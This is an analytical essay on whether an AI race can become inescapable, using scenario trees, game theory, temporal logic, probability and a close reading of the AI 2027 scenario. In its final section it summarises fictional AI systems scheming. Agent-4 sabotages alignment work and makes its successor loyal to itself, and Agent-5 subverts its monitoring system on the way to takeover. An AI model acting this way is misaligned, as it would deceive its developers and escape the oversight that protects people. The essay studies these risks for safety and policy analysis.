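# Lock-in and points of no return in branching scenarios of an AI race

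## Scenario trees, AI races and what lock-in means

An AI race is a contest in which two or more leading developers or countries advance artificial intelligence as fast as they can because each fears the others. Several recent forecasts, including the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, describe a late stage of such a race, in which AI already does much of the research that improves AI and a lead of a few months can decide the outcome. The question behind these forecasts is whether anyone can still stop if developers are still racing when AI begins to improve itself.

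A scenario tree models the future as states of the world with possible transitions between them. Each complete path through the tree is one possible history. The race is inescapable if no path from it leads to a safe state, one in which the racers restrain development or have its risks under control. (Definitions of "safe" vary between papers.) This property can be stated exactly in temporal logic, the logic of what holds at later moments. Often a path to safety exists, but the people who would have to take it have reasons not to. Treaties or inspections might help in that case by changing those people's reasons, but they can't help if there is no path to safety.

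### How a scenario tree works

In the 1970s, Reinhard Selten, a game theorist who later shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, and Amos Perlmutter, a political scientist who specialized in the Middle East, developed one such method, called scenario bundle analysis. They first applied it to the Persian Gulf. Experts on a region identify the actors, what they want and fear, and what they are able to do. The experts rank outcomes from better to worse, without having to assign the exact numbers that ordinary game theory often requires. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) turned the method into formal definitions precise enough to implement in software.

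In their version, a tree consists of positions, each labelled with whoever or whatever acts there. At a decision position, an actor or coalition chooses among the options it has the capability and authority to take, and each option is a branch. At an event position, something happens or doesn't without anyone choosing it, such as an earthquake or a financial market crash. Analysts often give every position only two branches, so that an actor either takes an option or declines it, and an event either occurs or doesn't. Pitz and Ferraz give "analytical tractability" as the reason, but the simplification loses detail. A government that learns of a dangerous AI system might halt all training, cap its scale, demand inspections or seize the data centres. A tree with a single position for "pause or don't pause" leaves out the caps and inspections.

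Even a tree of two-way splits soon has a great many paths, and Pitz and Ferraz describe two ways to single one out. The first, backward induction, finds the most rational path. The analyst works out which ending each final actor would choose, then moves back one decision at a time to the root, treating the later choices as settled. In a worked example with four actors and five endings, this leads to the ending that one actor ranks lowest. That actor ranks two other endings highest, but the actors who make the relevant decisions prefer something else. The second method ignores preferences and finds the most likely path by assigning a probability to each branch, multiplying along each path and choosing the highest product. A branch of 0.7 followed by one of 0.8, for example, gives 0.56. When the two methods select different paths, Pitz and Ferraz interpret the difference as a sign of misperception,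 failed commitments or pressure to escalate.

Neither procedure can find a branch that the analyst left out, which is the weakness of claims that a race is inescapable. In an interview for the Nobel Prize website, *Reinhard Selten* (2004), Selten recalled that the experts in his 1976 Gulf study had all thought a revolution in Iran very unlikely and had good reasons, but it happened. He said they failed because political mass movements are hard to predict. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) similarly criticises two recent accounts in which AI gradually displaces human influence, because every feedback loop in them makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects real futures to branch and reverse more than such stories do. An analyst who claims that no path from a race leads to safety must have thought of every path, since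 a single overlooked path to safety refutes the claim, whereas showing that escape is possible takes only one path that people could really follow.

Under Pitz and Ferraz's rules, an analyst stops extending a branch when the last step has little effect on anyone and no likely event remains, or when any further step would be speculation. A branch that stops at "the race continues" therefore doesn't establish that the race continues forever. To establish that, the analyst would have to explain why the state is absorbing, meaning that the world never leaves it once it has entered.

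Many sets of AI scenarios do not use this structure. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios built on two variables: whether automated research brings fast progress or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates or many compete. Each scenario has two endings. "Plateau" is a dated story with a single fork, at an event position. A leading company stakes everything on one enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, a mild "AI winter" follows; if it succeeds, capable open models spread and criminals use them for a wave of automated hacking. The think tank offers the set for testing policies against a range of futures. The set suits that purpose, but it is less useful for finding the last moment at which somebody could have turned one future into another, because that requires a map of the decisions that connect them.

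### Why rivals race

Game theorists usually explain a race with the prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose between restraint and racing, and neither can bind the other. In the table, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 its worst, and the first number in each cell is country A's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing, so A races. If B races, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing, so A still races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone.

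In a scenario tree of the same game, A moves first and B sees A's choice. Backward induction starts with B, who races whatever A has done. A foresees this, compares a payoff of 1 from restraining with 2 from racing, and races. The tree still contains a path on which both restrain, so the race isn't inescapable in the strict sense. It only looks inescapable to players who have these preferences and cannot make binding promises.

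Repeated play can support cooperation. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, lists a substantial literature that treats arms races as prisoner's dilemmas over many rounds, along with models in which the threat of later retaliation supports cooperation. He also points out that the assumption of repeated play fits international crises badly, and that nobody can repeat the game after carrying out the ultimate threat. The same problem may arise late in an AI race if the first country to build a far more capable system leaves its rival no later round in which to retaliate.

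The result also depends on how the outcomes are ranked. If each country's two highest rankings are swapped, so that shared restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which shared restraint is also an equilibrium. Robert Jervis used that game in 1978 to model the security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe. O'Neill adds that governments apparently end up at the worse equilibrium anyway, each afraid of what the other will do. Reassurance might be enough to prevent that in a stag hunt, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a fully reassured country would still race. An author who starts from the prisoner's dilemma derives the race from the payoffs, but those payoffs are an assumption about what governments want.

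### Three senses of lock-in

Economists speak of lock-in when a market settles on one technology and ordinary incentives no longer shift it. Arthur (1983) begins *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers don't care which side of the road they use. By chance one side gets ahead, everyone then benefits from joining it, and soon all the traffic is there. His model has two technologies, A and B, and a queue of adopters in random order. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B, and each technology becomes more valuable with every adopter. If each new adopter adds *s* to a technology's value, someone who initially values B above A by *g* will choose A once A's lead in adopters exceeds *g*/*s*. A matching threshold applies when B leads. Between the two thresholds, A's lead rises and falls at random. Beyond either one, everyone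 picks the leader, so its lead only grows and the market is locked in.

Arthur proves that the market reaches one threshold or the other with probability one, and that an observer who doesn't know the order of the queue cannot predict which. The irreversibility therefore follows from the model, but only under certain conditions. If the gains from further adoption run out, both technologies may survive. A large subsidy for the losing technology can also move the whole market to it, although a modest one achieves nothing. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), likewise describes an outcome that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily change, which is a weaker claim than that nobody can change it.

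AI that speeds up AI research looks like a case of increasing returns, but Arthur's result doesn't carry over directly, because he deliberately left out strategic behaviour, such as adopters fearing or trying to outwit one another. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) comes closer to describing a race. Its graph leads from the present to four long-run outcomes, and its branch points are mostly limits of technology and physics, such as the energy that computation needs. Takahashi assumes that rivals normally catch up and temporary imbalances even out. But an AI agent that gains a large lead by luck might convert it into permanent dominance before the others can catch up. The argument depends on how long catching up takes, which Takahashi doesn't estimate.

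A second sense of lock-in concerns how long institutions or values last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that pursue those values competently for millions of years, plausibly trillions. *What is lock-in*, a collection of definitions, includes an earlier one from Riedel, in which values are locked in when a single decision-making agency is at the top of the world order, runs on AGI, and has values that don't change. This kind of lock-in might follow a race, but it describes the race itself poorly, because a race could be impossible to leave and still be over in eight months.

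The third sense comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the work on *AI 2027*. His essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines the point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", which may pass without any visible event. In his first example, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it (make it reliably pursue the aims its makers intend), and competitors are about to build their own, with too little time left to persuade them of the danger. It is already too late, even though the conquest may take years. In the second, AI earns so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown while safety techniques fall behind. In the third, tools of persuasion have damaged public debate so badly that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. His companion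 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, puts the threshold at losing "most of" that ability. Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance this will happen years before economic growth speeds up, and he allows that influence might drain away over several years rather than vanish on one date.

Kokotajlo's examples assume irreversibility rather than demonstrate it. The competitors cannot be persuaded in time because the example starts from that premise. His definition also concerns what one group of people can do, which is narrower than what can happen. Even when no decision can stop a race any longer, an event still might. A giant training run might disappoint, as in "Plateau", and progress might stall without anyone having chosen restraint. A stricter point of no return is the transition or date after which no path, however lucky,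 leads to a safe state. Before either point there is a decision window, the period in which some actor can still bring about a safe state. Its length depends on the actor, since safety researchers may have run out of influence while a head of government could still halt the training runs.

### When safety measures count as mature

A race that nobody can leave is less alarming if developers already know how to build safe systems, so it matters whether the race locks in before safety measures mature. A useful standard for maturity is evidence strong enough to rule out catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend and causes a disaster, and to convince competent people outside the company that built the system. More research doesn't meet this standard unless it produces such evidence.

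Developers have begun to write down arguments of this sort. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models that the AI company Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by those models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR, an independent evaluator. A commentary, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, welcomed the report as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to use.

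In February 2026 Anthropic made the next such argument, concluding that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. That finding was about the evidence and doesn't mean that the risk was high. But by the standard above, a developer whose models are safe but who cannot yet show it has not reached maturity. A late-stage race makes the standard harder to meet, because each safety case covers particular models, and the next model may be in use before anyone has finished checking the evidence on the last.

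## What it means for a race to hold globally

If safety measures are still immature late in a race, much depends on whether the racers can leave it. Calling the race "global" doesn't settle whether they can, because the word can mean either that every leading developer takes part or that the race continues at every later moment.

Neither meaning implies the other. If three companies lead the field and one stops training for six months, the race no longer covers every leading developer, but the world is still in a race state because the other two carry on. If instead all three race as fast as they can until one wins after eight months, the race covers every leading developer but ends within a year.

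The claim about developers is just "company 1 is racing, company 2 is racing and company 3 is racing", which needs no reference to time. The claim about later moments needs a special operator, and logicians reserve the phrase "holds globally" for that. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) uses it for a statement that is true in every state on every path. The paper also uses "global states" for the condition of all of a system's components at one moment, so even specialists use the word both ways. A race state requires only that at least two leading developers are racing, and "holds globally" describes how long that lasts.

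### Always and eventually

The operators for later moments come from philosophers' work on tenses. Amir Pnueli applied them to computing in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) because he wanted to prove that programs such as operating systems work correctly. An operating system is not supposed to finish, so its correctness depends on what it does over time, not on a final answer. Pnueli used two operators, F p for "It will be that p" and G p for "Henceforth always p". Each describes a single course of events, or path. F safe is true of a path if some state on it is safe, and G race is true of a path if the developers are racing at every moment on it. Pnueli counted the present as part of the future, so G race implies that they are racing now.

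An analyst can also nest these operators. G(race implies F safe) holds on a path if every moment of racing is eventually followed by a safe state. G(late race implies G late race) holds on a path if a late race, once it begins, never ends.

Pnueli's logic for programs can also apply to companies and governments, because it requires only a set of states, a relation showing which state can follow which, and a starting state. He remarked that this covers engineering and even biological systems, as long as they change in discrete steps. An analyst can divide an AI race into such steps by counting in months, or in decisions, as a scenario tree does.

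Pnueli's rule for proving that something always holds is to show that it holds at the start and that no permitted transition makes it false. Someone who claims that developers will never reach safety after a certain date must therefore show that no transition available after that date leads from an unsafe state to a safe one.

A system satisfies a formula of Pnueli's logic only if all the system's paths satisfy it. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman pointed out in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002) that this prevents the logic from expressing possibility. An analyst can use it to state that every path fails to reach safety, but not that some way out stays open at each moment of the race. Stating the latter requires a second kind of operator that ranges over paths.

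### Six states and a point of no return

*Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (Clarke and Emerson, 1981) describes an algorithm that checks a finite system against formulas of a branching-time logic. *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time* (Emerson and Halpern, 1985) sets out this kind of logic, in which each operator has two letters. The first is A for "on all paths" or E for "on some path". The second is F for some moment on the path, G for every moment, or X for the next one. EF safe means that at least one path from the present state reaches safety.

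A small model of an AI race shows how the pairs differ. It has six states.

| State | States that can come next |
|---|---|
| Early race | Early race, late race, verified pause |
| Late race | Late race, catastrophe, dominance by one developer |
| Verified pause | Safe outcome |
| Safe outcome | Safe outcome |
| Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Dominance by one developer | Dominance by one developer |

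The last three states are absorbing. Clarke and colleagues require every state to have a successor, so a state that ends the story leads only back to itself. Published models of AI races have similar elements. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for instance, two countries each choose to race or pause, and one possible result is a catastrophe in which one or both sides rush and safety fails.

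Two simplifications in the table favor the pause over the race. In the table, the pause always lasts until the safety work is done, and a developer that wins the race never goes on to make the world safe. An analyst who trusted the winner would add a link from winning the race to a safe world.

One can find the states where EF safe is true by working backwards with a rule that Emerson and Halpern prove. EF safe is true in a state if the state is already safe, or if EF safe is true in at least one possible next state. The safe outcome therefore qualifies. The verified pause qualifies because the safe outcome can follow it, and the early race because a pause can follow it. Another round adds no states, since the late race leads only to itself, catastrophe and dominance, none of which has qualified. Counting the pause itself as a safe state gives the same result. A computer can do this for much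 larger models. Clarke and colleagues checked systems with several hundred states in seconds.

A point of no return is a transition from a state where EF safe is true to one where it is false. In this model, the only such transition is the step from early race to late race. A path can contain at most one, because once safety is unreachable from a state, it is unreachable from every later state on the path.

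The formula "race, and AG not safe" describes an inescapable race: developers are racing now, and no path from here reaches safety. AG race would mean that developers are racing at every point on every path. This is false of the late race, which can end in catastrophe or in dominance, and developers are no longer racing in either state. The game in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also ends, as soon as one player deploys artificial general intelligence, whether or not the system is aligned.

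| Formula | Meaning | States where it is true |
|---|---|---|
| AG race | On every path the race never ends | None |
| EG race | On at least one path the race never ends | Early race, late race |
| AF safe | Every path reaches the safe outcome | Verified pause, safe outcome |
| EF safe | At least one path reaches the safe outcome | Early race, verified pause, safe outcome |
| AG not safe | No path reaches the safe outcome | Late race, catastrophe, dominance |

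The early race satisfies EF safe but not AF safe, so safety is possible from there but not inevitable. EG race is true in both race states only because the table lets each of them repeat forever. An analyst who finds an endless race absurd can exclude those paths. Clarke and colleagues do this with "fairness" conditions, which allow only paths on which a chosen condition keeps recurring. If the condition is "nobody is racing", the late race must end, but it can still end only in catastrophe or dominance, not in safety.

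### When no developer can leave alone

EF safe does not specify who would have to act. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a railway crossing. A train can ask to enter, a controller can grant permission, and the train can then go in or not. There is always some path on which the train enters the crossing. The controller alone can keep the train out permanently but cannot make it enter, although the two together can bring it in.

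Alur and colleagues use a logic whose formulas name the players who can bring about an outcome. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F safe means that the group A has a strategy that reaches safety whatever everyone else does. They call this guarantee "adversarial possibility". The weaker "collaborative possibility" means only that safety could be reached if all the players cooperated.

Suppose the model gets one more edge, from late race to verified pause, which opens only if both leading developers choose to stop in the same period. If either carries on, the late race continues or ends in one of the two bad outcomes. EF safe is now true in the late race, so entering it is no longer a point of no return. ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F safe is also true, since the two developers can stop together. But ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F safe and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩F safe are both false. Neither developer can force an escape alone, because the other can prevent it by racing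 in every period.

The group of all players, including whatever stands for chance, is the other extreme. *Generating an ATL Model Checker using an Attribute Grammar* (Stoica and Stoica, 2018) connects this group to the earlier formula with the rule that a condition holds always and on every path exactly when all the players together have no way to break it. A race is therefore inescapable in the strict sense when the developers could not leave it safely even if everyone cooperated and they had the best possible luck. Few real situations are likely to be that bad, and people who say "nobody can stop" usually mean that no single developer can.

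Stoica and Stoica also analyze a small system, adapted from Alur and colleagues, in which two processes each control a switch that they can turn on but never off. The system fits a race well if "on" means that a developer has stopped for good. While neither developer has stopped, neither can guarantee that both will. Once developer 2 has stopped, developer 1 can guarantee it by stopping too. So a company that irrevocably stops by itself gives its rival sole power to end the race, though the rival may prefer to keep going and win.

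This example also affects Kokotajlo's weaker definition of the point of no return, the day on which one group of people loses its influence. A group that has no strategy for reaching safety can gain one later because someone else acts. Kokotajlo's definition allows for this recovery, unlike the strict one, in which no path is left. "No return" is therefore too strong a name for Kokotajlo's version unless the group's loss of influence is permanent.

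Alur and colleagues consider a variant in which the second process can make its move conditional, changing if the other process changes in the same step and otherwise staying put. A developer with such a move can guarantee that both stop or both race. It no longer risks stopping alone, although its rival can still block a joint stop. The move works only because the second process can react to the first within a single step. In an AI race, the developer would have to find out very quickly whether its rival had really stopped.

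A race can continue even when nobody is preventing it from ending. Suppose both developers want to stop, but can do so only if they choose the same one of two inspection schemes, at the same moment and without talking. Neither can guarantee that their choices will match or that they will differ. Alur and colleagues use a similar game to show that one player's inability to enforce a result doesn't mean that the other can prevent it. This cannot happen when players move one at a time, because then either a group can force the result or the remaining players can block it. In the scenario trees that Pitz and Ferraz describe, one actor or coalition chooses at each decision position, so an analyst could easily mistake a failure to coordinate for a refusal to stop.

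None of these formulas includes the players' preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the formula for the pair is true, yet both countries race. Strategic logic shows which agreements would be enough to end a race, but whether anyone would sign them depends on preferences.

### Adding a clock

Pnueli deliberately left out timing questions, such as whether a system would respond within ten milliseconds or ten seconds, but a decision window depends on them. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (Arias, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) combines strategic ability with clocks. In its models, a transition can have a guard, a condition on a clock that must hold before anyone can use the transition. A state can have an invariant, a condition that must stay true for the system to remain there.

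Suppose a clock starts at zero when the late race begins, and a guard on the joint exit keeps it open for only six months, perhaps because AI systems then change too fast for inspectors to follow. The clock reading is part of the model's state, so the late race in month three and the late race in month seven are different states, and EF safe is true only in the first. If an invariant also limits the late race to twelve months, a late race that is still going after month six must end badly by month twelve.

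The point of no return is now a date on which nobody has to decide anything and the world remains in the late race. Kokotajlo wrote that such a point might pass without any visible event, and a guard is a precise way for that to happen.

The decision window of a group is the period during which the group has a strategy for reaching safety. With the clock in place one can work out its length, and it differs between groups:

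- The two developers together need, say, two months to set up verification. They must start by month four, so their window is four months long.
- A government that could order both to stop needs the same two months plus three to pass a law. Its window is one month.
- One developer acting alone never had a strategy, so it has no window at all.

In month five the exit is still open, but it is too late to start using it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) similarly subtracts the delay before a response begins from the time a follower needs to catch up, and it stipulates the rule that finally closes its window.

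Arias and colleagues also distinguish strategies by what the players can observe. The two developers could race for almost four months and then stop, but only if they knew when the deadline was. If they didn't, stopping at once would still work, but waiting would risk missing the deadline. Uncertainty about the deadline therefore shortens the time a cautious group can safely wait, even when the deadline is far off.

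### The chance of getting out

So far the model distinguishes only possible outcomes from impossible ones. A race with an exit that developers almost never take satisfies the same formulas as a race with an easy exit, so the next step is to attach probabilities.

Suppose that in each period of the late race the developers leave for a verified pause with probability *q*, and the race ends in catastrophe or dominance with probability *c*. Otherwise it continues. They can escape in the first period, or survive one period and escape in the second, and so on. The total chance of ever escaping is

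*q* + (1 − *q* − *c*)*q* + (1 − *q* − *c*)²*q* + … = *q*/(*q* + *c*).

With *q* at 0.05 and *c* at 0.20, the average race lasts four periods, and four out of five races end badly even though exit was possible throughout.

The chance of escape depends only on the ratio of *q* to *c*. If everything happens ten times more slowly, so that *q* is 0.005 and *c* is 0.02, the chance of escape is still 20 percent. A slower race helps only if it lowers the danger by a larger proportion than it lowers the chance of agreement. Halving *c* to 0.10 while *q* stays at 0.05 raises the chance of escape to one in three.

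*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of people and language models playing an AI race game, also uses a constant chance of ending. After the fifth round and each later one, the race ends with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The game has no exit like the one in the six-state model, but if each round also had a 5 percent chance of escape, the four rounds in which the race cannot end would raise the total chance of escape from 20 to about 35 percent. The increase is this large because the chance of ending is high once the race can end.

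These figures assume that a pause always holds, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the key safety problems could need decades of work, and that developers that have been racing would struggle to stay paused for that long. If half of all pauses return to the late race before the work is finished, the effective exit chance falls from 0.05 to 0.025, and the chance of ever reaching the safe outcome falls from 20 to about 11 percent.

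Now let *c* be zero, so that only escape can end the race. If *q* stays constant, escape has probability one, because the chance of still racing after *n* periods is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. With *q* at 0.05 and monthly periods, 54 percent of races would still be running after a year. A path on which the race never ends still exists, so EG race remains true, but the probability of following it is zero.

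The result changes if the exit chance keeps falling. Let it start at 0.2 and halve every period, perhaps because each month of racing leaves the developers with more invested and less trust. The chance of never escaping is

(1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × …

which comes to about 0.65. So 65 percent of paths never leave the race, although every moment on every one of them has an exit. Around nine-tenths of the escapes that do happen come in the first three periods. A checker for branching-time formulas would report that EF safe is true throughout, and it would be right.

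A declining chance of exit leaves some races running forever only if the chances, added up over all periods, come to a finite total. If the chance starts at 0.2 and halves each period, the total is 0.4, and some races never end. If the chance were instead 0.2 divided by the number of the period, the total would grow without limit and eventual escape would be certain. But about 22 percent of races would still be running after a thousand periods, or 83 years if a period is a month, so that certainty would be little help to people who need safety measures this decade.

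An analyst who works without probabilities can get a similar guarantee from a fairness condition, which rules out paths on which an exit stays open forever and nobody takes it. Alur and colleagues use such conditions to ensure that a train eventually gets permission to enter the crossing. This is a reasonable design requirement for a computer's scheduler, but with rival governments it assumes what is in dispute, namely that someone will eventually take an exit that stays open. In the halving example, it would exclude paths that carry 65 percent of the probability.

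### Missing edges and the people who leave them out

If a race has a safe exit, the chance of taking it never falls below some fixed level above zero, and nothing else can end the race, then the developers eventually escape with probability one. A race can therefore lock in only if the model has no transition to safety, another terminal state such as catastrophe or dominance can come first, or the chance of exit falls towards zero fast enough that the developers may never take it.

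A claim about competing terminal states requires estimates of two probabilities, which people can dispute. A claim about a falling exit chance requires evidence of a trend, for example that agreements become harder to reach as the race goes on. A missing edge is harder to examine because the model contains nothing there to estimate. Sometimes an author derives the absence, as Arthur did for markets that lock in to one technology. In the six-state model, the late race has no edge to a pause only because the table doesn't list one.

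Ju (2024), in *Logic for conditional strong historical necessity in branching time*, offers a way to describe this difference. Ju starts from the rules that a person accepts about how the world develops. The person treats some of these rules as indefeasible, meaning that nothing could override them, and disregards any history that breaks one. For that person, something must happen if it happens in every remaining history. Adding an indefeasible rule can only remove histories, so the more of these rules someone accepts, the more things will seem inevitable. Ju notes that people may disagree about which rules are indefeasible.

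In Ju's main example, a tribe shuts a man in a cave with a lion that the tribe will release at midnight. Two small rooms open off the cave, one empty and one containing a tiger, and the man doesn't know which is which. The chief announces that the man will necessarily be in one of the rooms by morning, although he is free to stay in the cave. The necessity comes from the rule that people want to survive, which removes every history in which he stays with the lion.

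"No developer will stop once AI is doing the research" is a rule of the same type. It concerns motives, so two analysts could agree on every fact about the technology and still treat the rule differently. One might allow no exceptions and exclude every history with a late pause, in which case the finding that no late pause occurs simply follows from that assumption. The other might treat the rule as a strong tendency, keep those histories but give them a low probability, and conclude that the race is dangerous but escapable.

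Ju also warns against treating an outcome as necessary before the choice that would make it so. In Ju's example, a princess must point at one of two doors. If she picks the door with the lady behind it, she will necessarily be jealous, and if she picks the one with the tiger, she will necessarily be sorry. It doesn't follow that either her jealousy or her sorrow is necessary before she points. Similarly, in the early race of the six-state model, safety is certain if the developers pause and failure is certain if they enter the late race, but neither result is necessary while they can still choose.

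## AI 2027 and its single branch point

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario month by month from mid-2025 to October 2027, when a committee vote splits it into two endings. This vote is its only branch point. In the race ending, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, people survive and grow rich, while a small American committee controls the most powerful AI.

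### The race just before the fork

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. AI makes algorithmic research 10 times faster at DeepCent and 25 times faster at OpenBrain. DeepCent has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, OpenBrain has 20 percent, and all American companies together have 70 percent. Chinese hackers stole an earlier OpenBrain model in February, but wiretaps have since exposed China's last spy in the company, and new export controls on chips will probably widen the gap.

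A rough estimate suggests that OpenBrain could pause for a few months at most before losing its two-month lead, though not necessarily for exactly two. OpenBrain's speed-up was 10 times in June, which puts DeepCent in August roughly two months behind. In those two months, OpenBrain made as much progress as would take 20 to 50 months at the ordinary human pace. At a steady 10 times, DeepCent would need two to five months to make the same progress. The estimate is rough partly because the speed-up applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress.

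China wants an arms control treaty, but its overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere. American officials sketch what a treaty might contain but prefer to extend their lead, and they draw up plans to hand other companies' data centers to OpenBrain and to attack Chinese data centers. The situation differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides face the same incentives, because only the country that is behind wants to stop.

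### How long the decision window lasts

The race ending has four milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work on AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all intellectual work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
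| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

In AI 2027, the takeoff from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field lasts about nine months. It ends in December 2027, which is "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. Anyone who wanted to stop the race after AI automated coding had nine months at most.

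In practice they have less time. The first serious evidence against the AI appears in September and the vote is in October, so they have about three months after the evidence and about two after the vote.

That window may be too short for a treaty. In the slowdown ending, the two countries agree in July 2028 to replace their chips with ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI. They start in August, and the new chips are still a minority in October. If they had signed the same treaty in October 2027, they would still have been replacing chips when the window closed, although even a partial replacement would have made cheating harmful to the cheater. OpenBrain has a longer window because it can restrict its own model almost at once.

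The authors partly derive these dates. They estimate that people working without AI would need about 3.5 years, or 42 months, to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. AI speeds this work up 5 times at the start and 25 times at the end, and the speed-up grows exponentially in between. The step then takes

(42/5) × (1 − 1/5)/ln 5 ≈ 4.2 months,

in line with the authors' median of about four months. The story allows five. If AI sped up research only half as much throughout, the step would take twice as long. So the short window follows from the model, but the numbers that go into it are guesses, and the authors call all of them highly uncertain.

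The online edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* adds that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Nine months in the scenario could then be anything from less than two months to almost four years. If the interval between the first evidence and the end of the window scaled in proportion, it would last between 18 days and 15 months.

### A vote of six to four

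By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, a model that is better than any human at AI research. It is misaligned and plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain's written rules. All the evidence of its misalignment is circumstantial. When an older model, Agent-3, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage the work. Probes, which read the activity inside a neural network, indicate that copies are thinking about deception and AI takeover when their tasks give them no reason to, but probes also raise false alarms. The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement.

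In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Amid the outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so humanity's survival depends on how two of the ten members vote. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. But the public outcry and the evidence are the same before both votes, so the story doesn't explain why the two members would switch. In a scenario tree, this vote is closer to a chance event than to a decision predictable from the actors' preferences.

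After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4, and OpenBrain starts using it in November. China is now three months behind, and its leader is frightened by what Chinese safety researchers have told him. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and most of the American public favors talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees. In December senior officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice. They could probably still switch it off if they tried, but the point of no return passes unnoticed during a holiday season of great optimism. By mid-2028 Agent-5 has completely subverted the system that monitors it.

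OpenBrain begins the slowdown with a modest change, locking the memory bank that half a million copies of Agent-4 share. The copies keep running but have to send one another messages in English. OpenBrain then brings in dozens of outside alignment researchers, who question isolated earlier versions of the model. The versions contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

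This ending also has a point of no return. In April 2028 OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, Safer-4, and the alignment team knows it has "just one shot", because if Safer-4 is misaligned nobody will find out until it is too late. AI systems wrote most of the tests and most of the safety case, and opinions differ on whether Safer-4 is aligned. Some staff beg for more time and don't get it. If mature safety measures require evidence that convinces competent outsiders, these are not clearly mature. The ending is happy because AI 2027 stipulates that Safer-4 is aligned, although nobody in the story could be sure of it.

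### Whether the race stops in the slowdown ending

The United States and China agree to stop racing only in July 2028, three months after Safer-4 is built. OpenBrain loses its lead by changing course, and by December 2027 its models and those of its Chinese rival are about equally capable. By then the President has shut down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sold most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. This ends the race within the United States but makes China more afraid of an insurmountable American lead. China wants both sides to slow down, and considers going to war if it can't get that.

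Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the main obstacle as political, not technical. Both countries have been working on ways to verify an agreement, but neither wants to be seen giving in and neither is convinced the checks would detect cheating, so they do nothing. In February 2028, Safer-3 presents the President with the options of holding back, racing hard or making a deal, and he chooses to race.

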